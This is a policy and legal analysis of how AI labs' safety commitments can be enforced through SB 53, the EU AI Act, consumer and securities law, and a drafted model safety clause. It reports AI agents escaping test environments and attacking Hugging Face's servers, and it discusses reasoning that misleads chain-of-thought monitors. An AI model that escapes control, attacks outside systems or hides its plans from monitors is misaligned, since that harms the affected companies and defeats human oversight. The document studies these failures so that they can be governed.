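Someone who relied on a framework has a slightly better chance of enforcing it. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court can enforce a promise that the speaker should have expected others to act on, even if they gave nothing in return. A researcher who turned down another job because of Anthropic's pledge to pause could try this argument. She would have to show that her reliance was reasonable even though Anthropic had said it could revise the policy. Even if she won, a court would be more likely to award her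 lost salary than to order a pause.

OpenAI has made some promises to a party that can enforce them. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, so that he would not oppose its corporate restructuring. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, OpenAI also had a year to add to its nonprofit's board a director who did not sit on the company's board. It did so about six weeks before the deadline. The state could check the appointment from a list of directors, but it would need far more evidence to show that OpenAI had failed to prioritise safety.

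### What SB 53 lets California enforce

SB 53 gives the state a legal claim against a large developer that doesn't depend on a contract. The developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue.

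The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, lawmakers narrowed this ban by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company can therefore use the exemption only if it is honest and has reasonable grounds for what it says. The invented Safety Committee sincerely believed that its model gave novices no significant help, so a public statement saying so would meet the first requirement. It might fail the second, and so lose the exemption, because the committee relied on a pilot of twelve people and never saw the biologist's memo.

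The exemption applies only to statements. If a lab sincerely misreads its framework and omits a required safeguard, it has still failed to comply, although a court may consider the violation less severe. So in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's belief that it had read its framework correctly would not have been a complete defence.

*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a citizen who finds a clear violation can report it but can't collect anything or force the Attorney General to act.

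The state may also lack the information it needs. Companies must report certain serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report catastrophic dangers and requiring companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

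### Three releases without risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, made a new accusation about the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document from May. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that the framework calls for rating each new model from tier 1 to tier 3 in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

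OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any of the four areas. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control. The omission is striking because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that summer.

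OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the law.

The document's wording gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its tiers for manipulation and loss of control exploratory, except for loss of control through AI improving itself, which the Preparedness Framework covers. It also says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so it may have assigned them without publishing them.

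But SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra, it should have summarised the result. If it did not assess that risk, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for a model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks. The accusation is weaker on manipulation, because OpenAI says monitoring for it after release may work better than testing beforehand.

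The state could resolve much of this by asking for the assessments. It would then have to decide how to count the violations. At $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if it counted the three releases, or $12 million if it counted the twelve missing tiers.

### What Europe can ask to see

The European Union relies less on published documents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the European Commission in July 2025. A company that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, including why it considers the risk acceptable.

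The public may see only a summary of a lab's safety commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its full framework for California and the summary of its framework for Europe, so European officials can hold OpenAI to a longer text than Californians can read.

The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. A developer that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way of proving compliance. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million.

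Members of the public can't sue under the Code, so they depend on the AI Office to use its powers. But the Office can demand a lab's records instead of inferring what happened from a system card.

### Misleading the public

Consumer-protection law covers a company's statements whether or not they form part of a contract or a safety framework. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. The state therefore doesn't have to prove what someone believed, which is the hardest task in the good-faith cases.

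Private citizens used to be able to sue under this law without showing that they had lost anything. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, used it to sue Nike for allegedly misrepresenting conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, but in 2002 California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the state could regulate. Nike settled the following year. A lab that argued its safety claims were contributions to public debate could expect a similar ruling.

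In 2004 California's voters restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. People whom a lab exposes to a small risk of catastrophe usually haven't lost either. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation could sue if it had spent staff time countering a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as that work wasn't preparation for the lawsuit.

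Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies are developing systems they cannot control. The plaintiffs are asking for court orders and no damages, but they will still have to show that they lost money or property.

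### California v. OpenAI

The state doesn't face that obstacle. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's main company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

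According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

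Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in secure environments under strict control and "with constant oversight". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The assurance about oversight looks easiest to test. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a promise of constant oversight during such tests would have been false, even if the staff had honestly underestimated the model. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be much easier to defend. The complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases these assurances, but their exact words, dates and context will matter a great deal at trial.

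The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. Its heading doesn't list SB 53, although a violation of another law can support a claim that a business practice is unlawful. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises, because public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, return money that people lost and impose $2,500 per violation on each responsible defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices.

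The penalty for each violation is small, but 401 violations would cost more than SB 53's maximum for one. In a 2022 case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Much of the dispute was over how to count brochures and other communications. If OpenAI loses, it will presumably argue that one misleading web page is one violation, however many people read it.

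OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint instead alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

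Other labs' failures could support OpenAI's argument that the attack was less foreseeable than Bonta alleges, but they wouldn't make a false assurance true. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter. The case is at its earliest stage, and the state has not yet proved any of the accusations.

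Other states have similar powers. The Florida Attorney General's office can enforce the state's consumer law in the public interest, according to the complaint Florida filed against OpenAI in June. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida was seeking up to $10,000 per violation, on claims that included fraudulent misrepresentation.

### What investors can sue over

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which gave a new group of people standing to sue. Section 11 of the federal Securities Act lets people who buy shares issued in a public offering sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

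Safety claims are often opinions, though. The US Supreme Court considered a company's stated opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and two pension funds sued.

Justice Kagan explained that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead by omission, because investors assume a company has a suitable basis for its opinion. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or knew the government took the opposite view, its statement could mislead investors even if its managers believed it. A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. In Kagan's example, it could stay silent about one junior lawyer's objection if six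 senior colleagues had approved the practice.

Suppose the lab with the Safety Committee had told investors, "We believe our model gives novices no significant help." The biologist's disagreement alone might not make that statement misleading, any more than the junior lawyer's would. But investors would expect the committee to have seen the main criticism of its evidence, and not to have relied on a pilot meant only to check the instructions. *Omnicare* therefore allows a challenge to the basis of a sincere conclusion, much as *Braganza* did for the shipping company's finding of suicide.

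*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) shows that this protection does not cover very general statements. Cigna, a health insurer, had said in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules and expected to keep allocating significant resources to compliance. Its code of ethics stressed the importance of acting with integrity. In January 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures, and its shares fell. A federal appeals court in New York dismissed the investors' claim because the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Cigna had also described the rules as complex and changing, which suggested caution more than confidence.

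Anthropic's expectation that it will "lead the industry" in reducing risk would probably receive the same treatment if it appeared in a prospectus. A statement that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights would be treated differently, because investors could check it against the company's records.

The successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus show how securities law can encourage precision. Anthropic first said that it might miss an acceleration in its research, then added a week later that it already had. A company takes a legal risk if it presents a past event as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, Facebook knew they already had. Whatever prompted Anthropic's correction, the company made it before selling any shares to the public, so investors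 have little to complain about on that point.

Investors would also struggle to base a claim on the system card for Mythos 5.2, although it appeared to conflict with what Anthropic told them a day later. The card was not the prospectus, the later filing disclosed that Anthropic had met its research threshold, and trading had not yet begun. Investors who sue over later statements outside a registration statement usually have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

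Outsiders can also use a lab's risk warnings against it. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. That warning helps protect Anthropic against claims by its shareholders, but the nonprofits now quote it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

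Shareholders can recover only for their own losses, however. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard and its share price rose because the next model came out sooner, they would have no loss to claim. They have another option because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Since the company is now listed, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue to enforce that duty. But Delaware law protects a director's decision unless the director was uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that no person of sound judgement would approve, so such a suit would probably succeed only in cases of extreme neglect.

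### When breaking a promise pays

A company that cared only about money would break a commitment if the gain exceeded the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose skipping a safeguard lets a lab launch 30 days early and make an extra $2 million in profit each day, for a gain of $60 million. The earlier example assumed that a lab caught in time would lose its saving. Here the lab keeps the $60 million even if it is caught, because a penalty often arrives long after a launch.

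| What the lab loses if caught | Total loss | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 penalty | $1 million | Certainty would not be enough |
| Twelve SB 53 penalties | $12 million | Certainty would not be enough |
| One SB 53 penalty and $99 million in lost business | $100 million | More than 60% |
| The same, plus 40,000 consumer-law violations at $2,500 each | $200 million | More than 30% |
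| The same, plus a European fine of $600 million | $800 million | More than 7.5% |

If the lab were worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost its owners $5 billion, and a 1.2% chance of being caught would be enough to deter them. That loss can't simply be added to the others, because share prices already reflect expected fines and lost customers. Managers may also care more about this quarter's launch than about a fall in the share price after they have left.

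The assumption about lost business matters most, and evidence from other industries is mixed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies caught misreporting their finances lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, which leaves little sign of a reputational loss. Investors and customers stop trusting a company that cheats them, but many still do business with one that harms other people.

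Broken safety promises fall somewhere between the two. A customer may leave a lab whose agents attack other companies' servers, since the customer's own servers could be next. The customer has less reason to leave a lab whose weak filter slightly raised the risk of a biological attack. Reputation may therefore be least effective at deterring the violations that most worry the public.

Taking away a lab's gain would deter it more than a modest increase in the fine. If a court made the lab in the example surrender its $60 million gain as well as losing $100 million, the chance of being caught needed to deter it would fall from 60% to 37.5%. Bonta's request for OpenAI's profits could have this effect if he wins. An order that stops a launch is more effective still, but the state has to learn of the danger in time.

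### The incentive to write less

Laws that punish companies for breaking their own promises give them a reason to promise less. *Singh* adds to the problem by making general language safer than specific language. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a lab to replace "two people must approve" with "we use appropriate controls".

The size of this effect depends on the penalty. Suppose an honest lab that makes a precise promise has a 10% chance each year of breaking it by accident. With a $1 million penalty, the promise costs the lab about $100,000 a year on average, which gives a large company little reason to rewrite its framework. With a $100 million penalty, the average cost is $10 million a year, and the lab has much more reason to follow the lawyer's advice. SB 53's current maximum penalty is too low to deter a profitable breach by itself, but it also gives labs little financial reason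 to be vague, though they may worry more about headlines saying they broke the law.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is consistent with the objection. It is the text California can enforce, and its most awkward categories use words such as "exploratory" and "as appropriate". But OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation, so the hedges may reflect weak science as much as legal caution. Despite the hedges, The Midas Project found something specific to check.

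Higher penalties therefore need to come with minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how a company sets thresholds, assesses risks and chooses safeguards, but doesn't specify how strict any of these must be. Regulators could also treat a lab leniently if it promptly disclosed an accidental breach, which would make precise commitments less risky for honest companies. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

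### The promise outside the legal document

A lab can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so breaking a promise in the voluntary policy isn't automatically a violation.

Separating the two documents lets a lab experiment with ambitious commitments in the voluntary one without turning every missed goal into an offence. The legal document can also be broader. OpenAI's covers manipulation and loss of control, and counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe harm, whereas its Preparedness Framework addresses harm to thousands of people.

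However, the strongest promise in the voluntary document may have no clear equivalent in the enforceable one. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, and OpenAI's tier 3 for cyberattacks describes nearly the same abilities. In the legal document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it "may" approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. A reader can infer that development should otherwise stop, but OpenAI doesn't say so there.

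The voluntary document still has some legal weight. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the compliance framework. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, the state could challenge the announcement. Consumer law might apply too. It would be harder to take legal action against a lab that broke a voluntary promise and kept quiet about it.

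*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, addresses how California should implement SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

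The report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The additional verification it calls for would nevertheless create more work for both companies. The choice about detail affects the two-document problem. If California required each framework to state what a lab will do at its highest danger level, OpenAI would have to either put its promise to halt development into the document the state can enforce or publicly commit to something weaker.

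## A model clause, tested against four ways of evading it

A lab could publish this invented sentence tomorrow without changing anything it does:

> If we judge that a model poses serious risk, we will make appropriate efforts to strengthen safeguards before release.

The lab decides what is serious and what is appropriate, and "we" could be anyone from an engineer to the chief executive. The sentence doesn't require the lab to write down its reasons or show them to anybody.

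### From one sentence to seven paragraphs

The rewritten clause replaces "if we judge" with a default that the safeguards apply unless the lab shows that the model doesn't need them. It also replaces "serious risk", which a committee can't test for, with a specific danger that it can, help with biological weapons. A lab would need a similar clause for cyberattacks.

The clause replaces "we" with a committee chaired by a named officer. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Outsiders can more easily check whether somebody holds a particular post than whether a team still exists. If the post is empty, nobody can show that the model is safe enough, so the safeguards stay on.

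A committee could pass the test in *DV Realty* just by being sincere, so the clause also requires an argument that a reasonable expert could accept. It replaces "appropriate efforts" with a benchmark based on the lab's own practices, like the one in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis*. The clause's remaining paragraphs add dated reasons, a narrow exception for rivals, a way to depart openly in an emergency, a delay like the one in *Halliburton*, and a reviewer.

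An outside body chooses the reviewer, and the lab can object only on specified grounds. The five candidates in the earlier example would catch between 30% and 90% of a lab's self-serving calls, or 64% on average. If the body drew a name at random and the lab could turn down one candidate without giving a reason, the lab would reject anyone likely to catch more than the replacement, and the average would fall to 52%. In the example of a hundred launches, that is barely enough if a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and too little if it is 100 times as bad.

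> *Illustrative clause*
>
> 1. We will treat each new model as able to give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, unless our Safety Committee, chaired by the Chief Risk Officer, shows otherwise with an argument a reasonable expert could accept. Missing, inconclusive or unregistered tests do not count in the model's favour. Nobody may overrule the committee to allow a release.
> 2. Before releasing such a model, even as a preview, we will strengthen its safeguards against giving that help. We will give this work at least as much staff, computing power and senior attention as our priority products. Lost revenue is no reason to do less.
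> 3. Before running each test, the committee will register it and what the results would mean. It will publish dated reasons for its conclusion before release. Only the reviewer will see details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.
> 4. We may relax a safeguard only if identical tests show that a rival's released model has made it useless. We will give 14 days' notice. The change will lapse after 60 days unless we prove the case again.
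> 5. If following this clause would increase danger, the committee may depart from it at once. It will tell the reviewer within 24 hours and the public within 14 days. Without the reviewer's agreement, a departure cannot bring a release forward or last more than 30 days.
> 6. If we change this clause, we will follow both versions for 60 days. After that, we will keep following both for any model whose training had already begun.
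> 7. An outside body named in this policy will choose the reviewer for a fixed term. We may object only to a conflict of interest or poor security. The reviewer will see all the evidence and publish, before release, whether the committee's conclusion was reasonable.

"Significant help" is still vague, but paragraph 3 requires the committee to define it for each test. Before the written exercise, for example, the committee might adopt the 20-point mark suggested earlier. In Kaplow's terms, the lab writes a standard years ahead and turns it into a rule a few weeks before each test, when it knows what the test can measure but not how the model will score.

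### Four ways round it

Suppose the lab from the earlier example, whose committee meets on 12 March, wants to launch on 24 March as planned without strengthening its safeguards.

The lab can use thin evidence to conclude that the trigger hasn't been met. Under the loose sentence, the committee's view of its twelve-person pilot is enough. The lab could also repeat a test until it got the result it wanted. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, five independent runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one false clearance, and the lab could report only that run. Under the clause, neither unregistered runs nor an inconclusive pilot count in the model's favour. The committee would also have to explain the 23-point gap in the written exercise. The lab would probably need to run the six-week trial that the biologist asked for or adopt the stronger safeguards. It could still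 put little effort into a registered test. Readers of the published results would probably miss this, but the reviewer might notice it in the test logs.

Postponing the finding is easier still under the loose sentence. If the lab launches on 24 March and the committee reports on 5 May that the model is dangerous, a promise to act "before release" requires nothing, because the release has already happened. Anthropic's policy has a milder version of this problem. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed, so a later determination means a later deadline. Under the clause, the lab gains nothing by waiting, because the safeguards are required until the committee makes its case. The lab might instead hand the model to a partner company and call it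 joint research. The word "preview" in paragraph 2 was meant to prevent this, but a determined lawyer could dispute what it covers.

The loose sentence contains no exception for rivals, but when a competitor does less, the lab can still decide that only modest efforts are "appropriate", without mentioning the competitor. Even a badly written exception is easier to criticise, because critics can quote it. When OpenAI published its own exception in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements". Under the clause, the lab must test its own model and the rival's in the same way, and can relax only a safeguard that the rival's model has made useless. It can't test safeguards that don't show in a model's answers, such as staff who review suspicious accounts, so it may underestimate a careful rival's safeguards.

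Finally, the lab can amend the text. Without the clause, it could change "serious risk" to "catastrophic risk" on 11 March, and the old promise would no longer apply when the committee met. Under the clause, both versions would bind the lab until 10 May, and the old one would continue to cover this model, whose training began long before the change. The lab could still reinterpret the old words without changing them, as OpenAI did with "in conjunction with". The reviewer would then have to decide whether the new reading was reasonable and publish the answer before the launch.

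| Strategy | Loose sentence: what outsiders see | Loose sentence: what stays hidden | Model clause: what outsiders see | Model clause: what stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | A launch announcement | The pilot, the memo and any discarded tests | Dated reasons and the reviewer's conclusion | How hard the testers tried, unless the reviewer finds out |
| Postponed finding | A launch announcement | That the committee hadn't decided | Stronger safeguards, or an argument for leaving them off | Access that the lab doesn't call a release |
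| Rival's conduct | Probably nothing | That a rival affected the decision | Notice of the change, the case for it and an end date | The rival's internal safeguards |
| Late amendment | New wording, if anyone compares the texts | Which model prompted the change | Both texts, and how long the old one applies | Why the lab wanted the change |

The reviewer would see much of what the last column lists as hidden from the public, but not the rival's files. The reviewer also couldn't easily discover a motive that nobody wrote down.

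### When an honest lab has to depart

A week after a release, the lab discovers that its model can disable hospital software, a danger the clause doesn't cover. It wants to move 15 of the 20 engineers working on its biological filter to this problem for three weeks, which would break the effort benchmark in paragraph 2. Paragraph 5 lets it move them that afternoon. It tells the reviewer by the next day and the public within two weeks, by which time it may have repaired the fault. If publishing the details would help attackers, it can announce that it has departed from the benchmark and show the details only to the reviewer.

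The lab has to be able to act before it explains itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. That alert would be wasted if a committee had to give two weeks' notice before acting. The lab can withdraw a model or delay its next one at any time, because extra protection doesn't require a departure.

Labs can also routinely disclose surprises. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the company had seen over the previous six months. This is useful, but some of those surprises could have been months old when the public learned of them. A departure from a safety promise needs a shorter deadline, because people may be relying on the safeguard the lab has just dropped.

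The second honest lab finds that a safeguard it planned reduces safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software checks it for signs of dangerous plans. The lab has promised to train its model so that such plans no longer appear in its written reasoning. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists this kind of training among the methods to avoid, because a model can learn to write innocent reasoning that doesn't match what it does.

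Suppose that before the training, the model pursued a dangerous plan in 100 of 1,000 test conversations, and the monitor caught 90 of them. After the training, the model pursues one in 80 of 1,000, and the monitor catches 48. Dangerous plans have fallen by a fifth, but the number the monitor misses has risen from 10 to 32. The lab should drop this safeguard, and a clause that forced the lab to keep it would be harmful.

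A dishonest lab could abuse this freedom by calling any expensive safeguard harmful. Paragraph 5 makes that less attractive because the lab can't use a departure to bring a release forward unless the reviewer agrees. A lab that only wanted to meet its launch date would therefore gain nothing from the departure. An honest lab can accept this limit because it wants a better safeguard before it launches anyway. An early release can occasionally reduce danger, for instance if defenders need a new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. In that case, the lab would have to persuade the reviewer.

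The loose sentence would also let both honest labs do the right thing, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from a lab that had moved its engineers to a new product or dropped a safeguard because customers disliked it.

### What the tighter wording costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. METR's example gives evaluators at least 20 business days by default, or about four weeks. A lab that released four major models a year could lose up to 16 weeks if it did no other work while waiting. It would lose less by running the review alongside the last stages of training. METR also lets a lab streamline its assessment of a model that is no more capable than one with an established safety record and creates no materially different risks. A lab could add the same shortcut to paragraph 1, because many releases are small updates.

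The default would also put safeguards on some harmless models. Suppose it added 16 such false alarms in the example of a hundred launches, and that one missed danger counts as much as 10 false alarms. The default would then be worthwhile if it prevented two missed dangers, but not if it prevented only one.

A second drawback is that more people learn sensitive facts. If each of 200 Anthropic employees with access to the unredacted Risk Reports had a 0.1% chance of leaking one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18.1%. Adding five reviewers with the same chance would raise it to about 18.5%. Publishing the reasons may be more dangerous. An attacker who reads that a model can't help with weapons because it fails at one particular step learns which step to get help with elsewhere. The public version may therefore have to leave out the most persuasive part of the argument.

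People may also write less candidly when they know their records will be reviewed. A biologist who knows that a reviewer will read her memo may soften it, or raise her concern by phone instead. A nervous committee may produce 200 pages that obscure the main weakness. Thorough reports are also hard to keep current. In July 2026 Anthropic began allowing Risk Reports to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff wouldn't have to add recent changes at short notice. A lab could limit the committee's reasons to three pages and require the committee to state the best evidence against its decision, which is hard to do with boilerplate.

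A drafter should worry most that labs may refuse to promise anything. Anthropic already says that it can't commit to its own industry recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally", and the threat of liability gives every lab a reason to prefer vague words. Suppose ten labs would adopt the loose sentence, which would stop 10% of their self-serving calls, but only two would adopt the full clause, which would stop 64%. If all ten labs make equally many such calls, the two with the full clause would prevent more of them than all ten with the loose sentence. But the eight that refused might be the most careless, and the stricter clause would not restrain them.

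A lab could adopt the clause in stages. Registering tests and dating reasons take little effort, and paragraph 6 is easy to accept for a lab that has no plans to weaken its promises. The reversed default and the independent reviewer are harder to accept, so a lab could first apply them to a single danger, or promise to adopt them once a set number of rivals have.

### METR's example framework

METR's example is a complete framework that developers can copy and adapt. It draws mainly on the European Code of Practice, and METR revised it in November 2025 to match SB 53 as well. METR doesn't consider it state of the art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable, and METR's *Published company policies* calls it "illustrative only". It is still a useful comparison because it covers most of the same points in language a lab could adopt.

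METR's trigger for biological weapons also contains a default. It names three models whose developers treated them as possibly dangerous as a precaution: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has reached the same level, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. This is more concrete than paragraph 1 because outsiders can look up the three models. But the presumption depends on test scores, so it doesn't apply if a lab hasn't run the tests.

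METR's text guards better against postponement because a lab using it would run light tests throughout development, including each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles and before giving the model new tools. The model clause takes effect only when a lab is about to release a model. Even if it had covered cyberattacks, it would not have applied to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released that model.

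METR also requires a lab to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. Paragraph 3 includes no such conditions for the period after the tests. A lab could easily add one, for example by promising to reconsider if more than ten dangerous requests a month got past the filter.

METR is weaker on exceptions. In its section on sabotage by AI models, it tells developers not to scale up designs whose reasoning people can't monitor, but lets them do so "if necessary for competitiveness" as long as they are open about the risks and develop ways to monitor them. The lab decides when competition makes this necessary, and it doesn't have to give evidence, observe a notice period or set an end date. The exception at least applies to a single practice rather than every safeguard.

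METR's text lets the lab choose its own evaluators but requires it to explain how it chose them, whereas paragraph 7 gives the choice to someone else. But METR's text protects evaluators better after their appointment. The lab can't retaliate over their findings, and it can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. If it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, it must treat its own assessment as less certain and allow a wider safety margin.

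METR's rule on open departures is broader than paragraph 5 in one respect. It requires the lab to list, at least once a year, every time it failed to follow its framework and why, including failures it never declared as departures. The rule doesn't require the lab to publish the list.

METR requires the board-level body that oversees risk and the internal auditors to approve amendments. The lab must also publish a material change within 30 days and explain it in a change log, but it can apply the new text without waiting. METR's own revisions show why a delay would help. In August 2025 its threshold for automated AI research covered models that could complete, with 50% reliability, projects that take an expert at least eight hours. By November METR had raised the minimum to 40 hours. The change log mentioned only "more clearly defined" thresholds for loss of control, although METR also provided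 a line-by-line comparison.

METR wasn't trying to launch a model, and it raised the security required at that threshold in the same revision. But if a lab had adopted both versions in turn, a model that could handle 20-hour projects would have immediately dropped below the threshold, unless the model also more than doubled the speed of the lab's researchers. Under paragraph 6, the lab would have kept the eight-hour threshold for 60 days while also meeting the higher security standard.

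The model clause differs most from METR's text when the safeguards don't work. Under the model clause, a lab can give its filter the staff and attention of a priority product, fail to block dangerous requests, and release the model anyway without breaking its promise, because the clause, like the sentence it replaced, is only a promise to try. Under METR's text, a lab that finds a risk unacceptable must not develop, release or use the model until it has made the risk acceptable, and must restrict or withdraw a model already on the market if necessary. For biological weapons, it must also verify that thousands of hours of attacks can't produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards. A lab could close this gap by adding to paragraph 2: "We will not release the model while its safeguards fail our registered tests." That would probably be the hardest part of the clause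 to get a lab to sign.
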